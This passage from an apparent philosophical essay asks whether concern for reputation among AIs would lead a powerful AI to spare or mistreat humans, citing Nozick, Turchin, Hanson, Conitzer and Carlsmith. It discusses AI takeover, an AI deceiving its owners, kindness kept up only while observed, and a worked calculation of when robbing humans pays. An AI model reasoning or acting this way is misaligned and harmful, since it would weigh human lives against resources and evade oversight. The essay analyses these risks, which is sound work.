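Experiments in which bad conduct spread from one topic to another suggest that current language models are not good at confining it to one. But those models learned from human writing and may have picked up the human association between different vices. They also use human language. Kant thought cruelty to dogs was dangerous because dogs resemble people. Similarly, a model that learned to ignore a human's pleas might more readily ignore another model's if both pleaded in the same words. Later AIs that exchanged information in some other form would resemble humans less.

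An AI could also harm humans without being cruel. In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick imagines that he enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in front of the only place he can do it, so each swing would smash the cow's skull. He takes no pleasure in this and would be glad if the cow were elsewhere. An AI that covered the Earth in solar panels might likewise take no pleasure in harming humans and be glad if they were elsewhere.

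Most parents would not want the man with the bat near their children, even though he isn't a sadist. He has shown that he values a small pleasure more than another creature's life, and they would wonder what he would do if a child were in the way. A weak AI could reason similarly about a strong one that had displaced humans. The weak AI uses electricity and computer chips, which are probably more useful to the strong AI than anything humans have. This may be the best reason to expect AIs to make the same inference, because it requires only that they compete for resources.

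The strong AI could reply that it has never taken anything from another AI, and it might be able to prove that it never would. People watch how a man treats his dog partly because they can't read his mind. If AIs could read each other's code or test each other's copies, they could check directly whether a partner would cheat them. The partner's treatment of humans would then matter much less to them, even though inspection could also make mistreatment easier to discover.

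### Copies and dominant systems

A man's neighbours form their opinions of him at least partly independently. If five people hear that he beat a dog, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding him, there is only a 3 per cent chance that none of them will. Five copies of one AI model would probably all react the same way. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of disapproving of some harm to humans, there is about a 50 per cent chance that none of the five will do anything about it, and adding more copies wouldn't change this.

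If the offender is also a copy, the other copies would probably have done the same in its place. A thief can distrust other thieves because each wants the loot for himself, but copies that all work towards the same goal have less to fear from one another.

A single AI might also become so powerful that it needs nobody's approval. Grace accepts that law can't restrain an agent more powerful than everyone else combined. Law also wouldn't be very secure if three agents together had as much power as everyone else, since three can conspire much more easily than millions. But she doesn't think humans need to be powerful themselves, because many powerful AIs, with no single group in control, could uphold a law that also protected the weak.

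In a related objection, a commenter on Hanson's post argued that a law everyone can accept must include effective ways to prevent power from becoming centralised, which he thought more likely if AIs were plentiful and competed with each other. Hanson assumes such a society but doesn't explain how to get one.

Turchin suggests that even if one AI takes over, it might have reasons to spare humans. Aliens, or more advanced AIs it might want to build, could find out how it treated humans. Sparing humans would also keep its options open, since it could still kill them later but couldn't easily bring them back. An AI that thinks aliens are unlikely might find this second reason more convincing, but it is only a reason to delay killing humans until the AI decides it has no further use for them.

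### The size of the gain

Turchin argues that *G*, the gain from mistreating humans, would be tiny for an advanced AI. He estimates that keeping one person alive in a space station would take about ten tons of material, so a station for all of humanity would weigh around 100 billion tons. An AI that controlled the inner solar system would need less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter to build it. Even a slight concern for its reputation could outweigh such a small saving, much as restaurants gave up eggs from caged hens when other eggs cost little more.

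But the people on this station have lost their planet. By the same figures, leaving them the Earth would deny the AI 60 billion times as much material as building the station. Turchin recommends leaving it, because it may contain unique information and its gravity makes it harder to mine than asteroids. But he admits that an AI in a hurry to surround the sun with solar collectors would want the Earth's matter. The fear of losing standing might therefore lead an AI to keep humans alive but not to leave them the Earth.

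Turchin considers an AI most dangerous when it is young. It has few resources, and humans may try to switch it off, so it has more to gain by getting rid of them. But it also depends heavily on others then and has much to lose by making enemies. As it gains resources, it has less reason to get rid of humans and less need for anyone's trust, and it is hard to say which will decline faster.

Suppose an AI gets 40 per cent of its income from trade with other AIs, and half of that trade would end if they learned that it had robbed humans. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, robbing humans costs it 10 per cent of its income on average. It would therefore rob them if their property would add 20 per cent to its income, but not if it would add 5 per cent. In this example, humans are safer if they own less, which is a problem for Hanson, who hopes their property will support them. He could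 reply that richer humans can afford to hire AIs to guard them. But the guards would need a reason to prefer a regular fee to taking everything at once, and that reason would again have to be law or reputation.

### What humans have that animals lack

Unlike animals, humans can agree to contracts, complain in words, own things and keep records of what an AI promised them. This should make an AI's treatment of humans more informative than a man's treatment of a cat. Observers can't easily tell from a man's cruelty to a cat whether he would repay a loan. An AI that cheats a human out of a payment has broken an agreement, which is directly relevant to anyone considering trading with it.

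Among people, however, breaking promises to the weak can damage a reputation less than breaking promises to equals. The United States broke many treaties with Native American nations in the nineteenth century, but European governments kept signing treaties with it. They evidently thought its treatment of weaker nations was poor evidence of how it would treat them. Other AIs might think the same about an AI that broke its promises to humans.

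Bargaining also requires having something that the other side can't just take. Turchin offers to pay any AI that spares him the value of his atoms, in paperclips if it prefers, but he doesn't explain how he would get the paperclips. Humans are in a much stronger position now, because they control the power stations and chip factories that AIs depend on. Any rights they want to bargain for would be easier to secure while they still have that control.

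Humans also build and train the AIs, whereas animals had no say in what people would be like. Developers could train AIs to report other AIs that exploit humans and to refuse to deal with them. They could try to keep any one model from becoming the only observer. But training may wear off, and competition may discourage developers from taking these measures. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour more dangerous versions.

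Conitzer raises a different problem, which would remain even if training worked perfectly. His ants want help with things they understand, such as building bridges and fighting anteaters. In one story, humans give them only this help and never study disease, so nobody can help when a fungus kills whole colonies. In another, the humans understand the fungus but may do only things that the ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which doesn't stop the disease, and never develop a medicine. Humans training a superintelligent AI might also fail to ask for what they most need.

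AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which condemns people who exploit the weak. Cows can't write, so humans have nothing comparable from them to learn from. But the same human writing describes what people do to cows, usually without criticism. Turchin also worries that an inexperienced AI could read books and papers on the dangers of AI as advice to deceive its owners and take over the world.

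### Pets, wildlife and livestock

Turchin quotes a Reddit user who wondered whether AIs would treat humans like wildlife, livestock, working animals or pets. The category matters for reputation because people risk far more disapproval for mistreating a dog than for mistreating a pig.

Pets have the most protection, but their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and how many there are. Nozick asked whether it would be all right to breed "natural slaves" who were contented with their lot, and whether domesticating animals had been something like this. An AI that bred docile, cheerful humans might have an excellent reputation among AIs that judged it by its humans' cheerfulness. It might also win praise for rescuing humans from dangers it had arranged, something Conitzer's anteater farmers do for their own satisfaction.

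Humans with nothing to offer might be more like wildlife. At best, an AI would protect them from a distance. Conitzer imagines humans who spread across the galaxy to keep ants safe, while treating the ant hill as sacred and never altering it. The ants stay on Earth and don't know that other planets exist. Wild animals usually get less attention than this. Hanson remarks that people pay lip service to wild animals but don't like them much, because the animals don't obey laws and are hard to form productive relationships with. Humans could obey the AIs' laws, but they might eventually also have little to offer in a productive relationship.

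In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska before one killed and ate him in 2003. Carlsmith wants people to approach AIs with some gentleness, but Treadwell's death shows that gentleness may not be returned. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), whose title refers to an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, he argues that human decency includes respecting the boundaries of those who want very different things. An AI that shared this value would leave humans alone even if no other AI were watching. But an AI that behaved well only for its reputation might stop once it was unobserved, as Turchin says of kindness put on for observers.

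Reputation does little to protect wild animals from habitat loss, their greatest danger. The dentist who killed Cecil the lion received death threats, but lions have lost most of their historic range, largely to farming and settlement, and hardly anyone's reputation has suffered for it. Those people were growing food and building houses, and no single one of them drove the lions out. If thousands of AIs each took a little more land and electricity, humans could lose most of what they had without any one AI doing something the others would remember.

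Livestock are in the worst position, because so many people benefit from using them. Humans would end up in that position only if AIs found them useful. Turchin suggests that they might sort rubbish or help an AI to simulate its own past, and the Reddit user thought AIs might farm them for some kind of information. If most AIs wanted the product, those that ran the farms would probably be as respectable as dairy farmers are now. They could also argue that these humans would never have existed without the farms. Nozick answered the same defence of eating animals by imagining a couple who have an extra child to eat when it is three. The child would not otherwise have lived, but once it exists it has claims on them.

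Machines would probably do most such jobs better, so humans seem more likely to end up like wildlife than like livestock. Other writers have questioned how much humans would gain from an AI's selfish reasons for sparing them. One commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a post in the spirit of Turchin's message, wasn't confident that these reasons would lead an AI to maintain lives worth living. One reply to the post accepted that some of them were valid reasons to keep some humans, but not to keep anywhere near the present number. An AI that looked after ten thousand people and let the rest die out might seem to other AIs much as a good zoo seems to people. Hanson's retirees would be better off than those ten thousand if the law held, because they would have a right to their property whether or not any AI found them useful or appealing.
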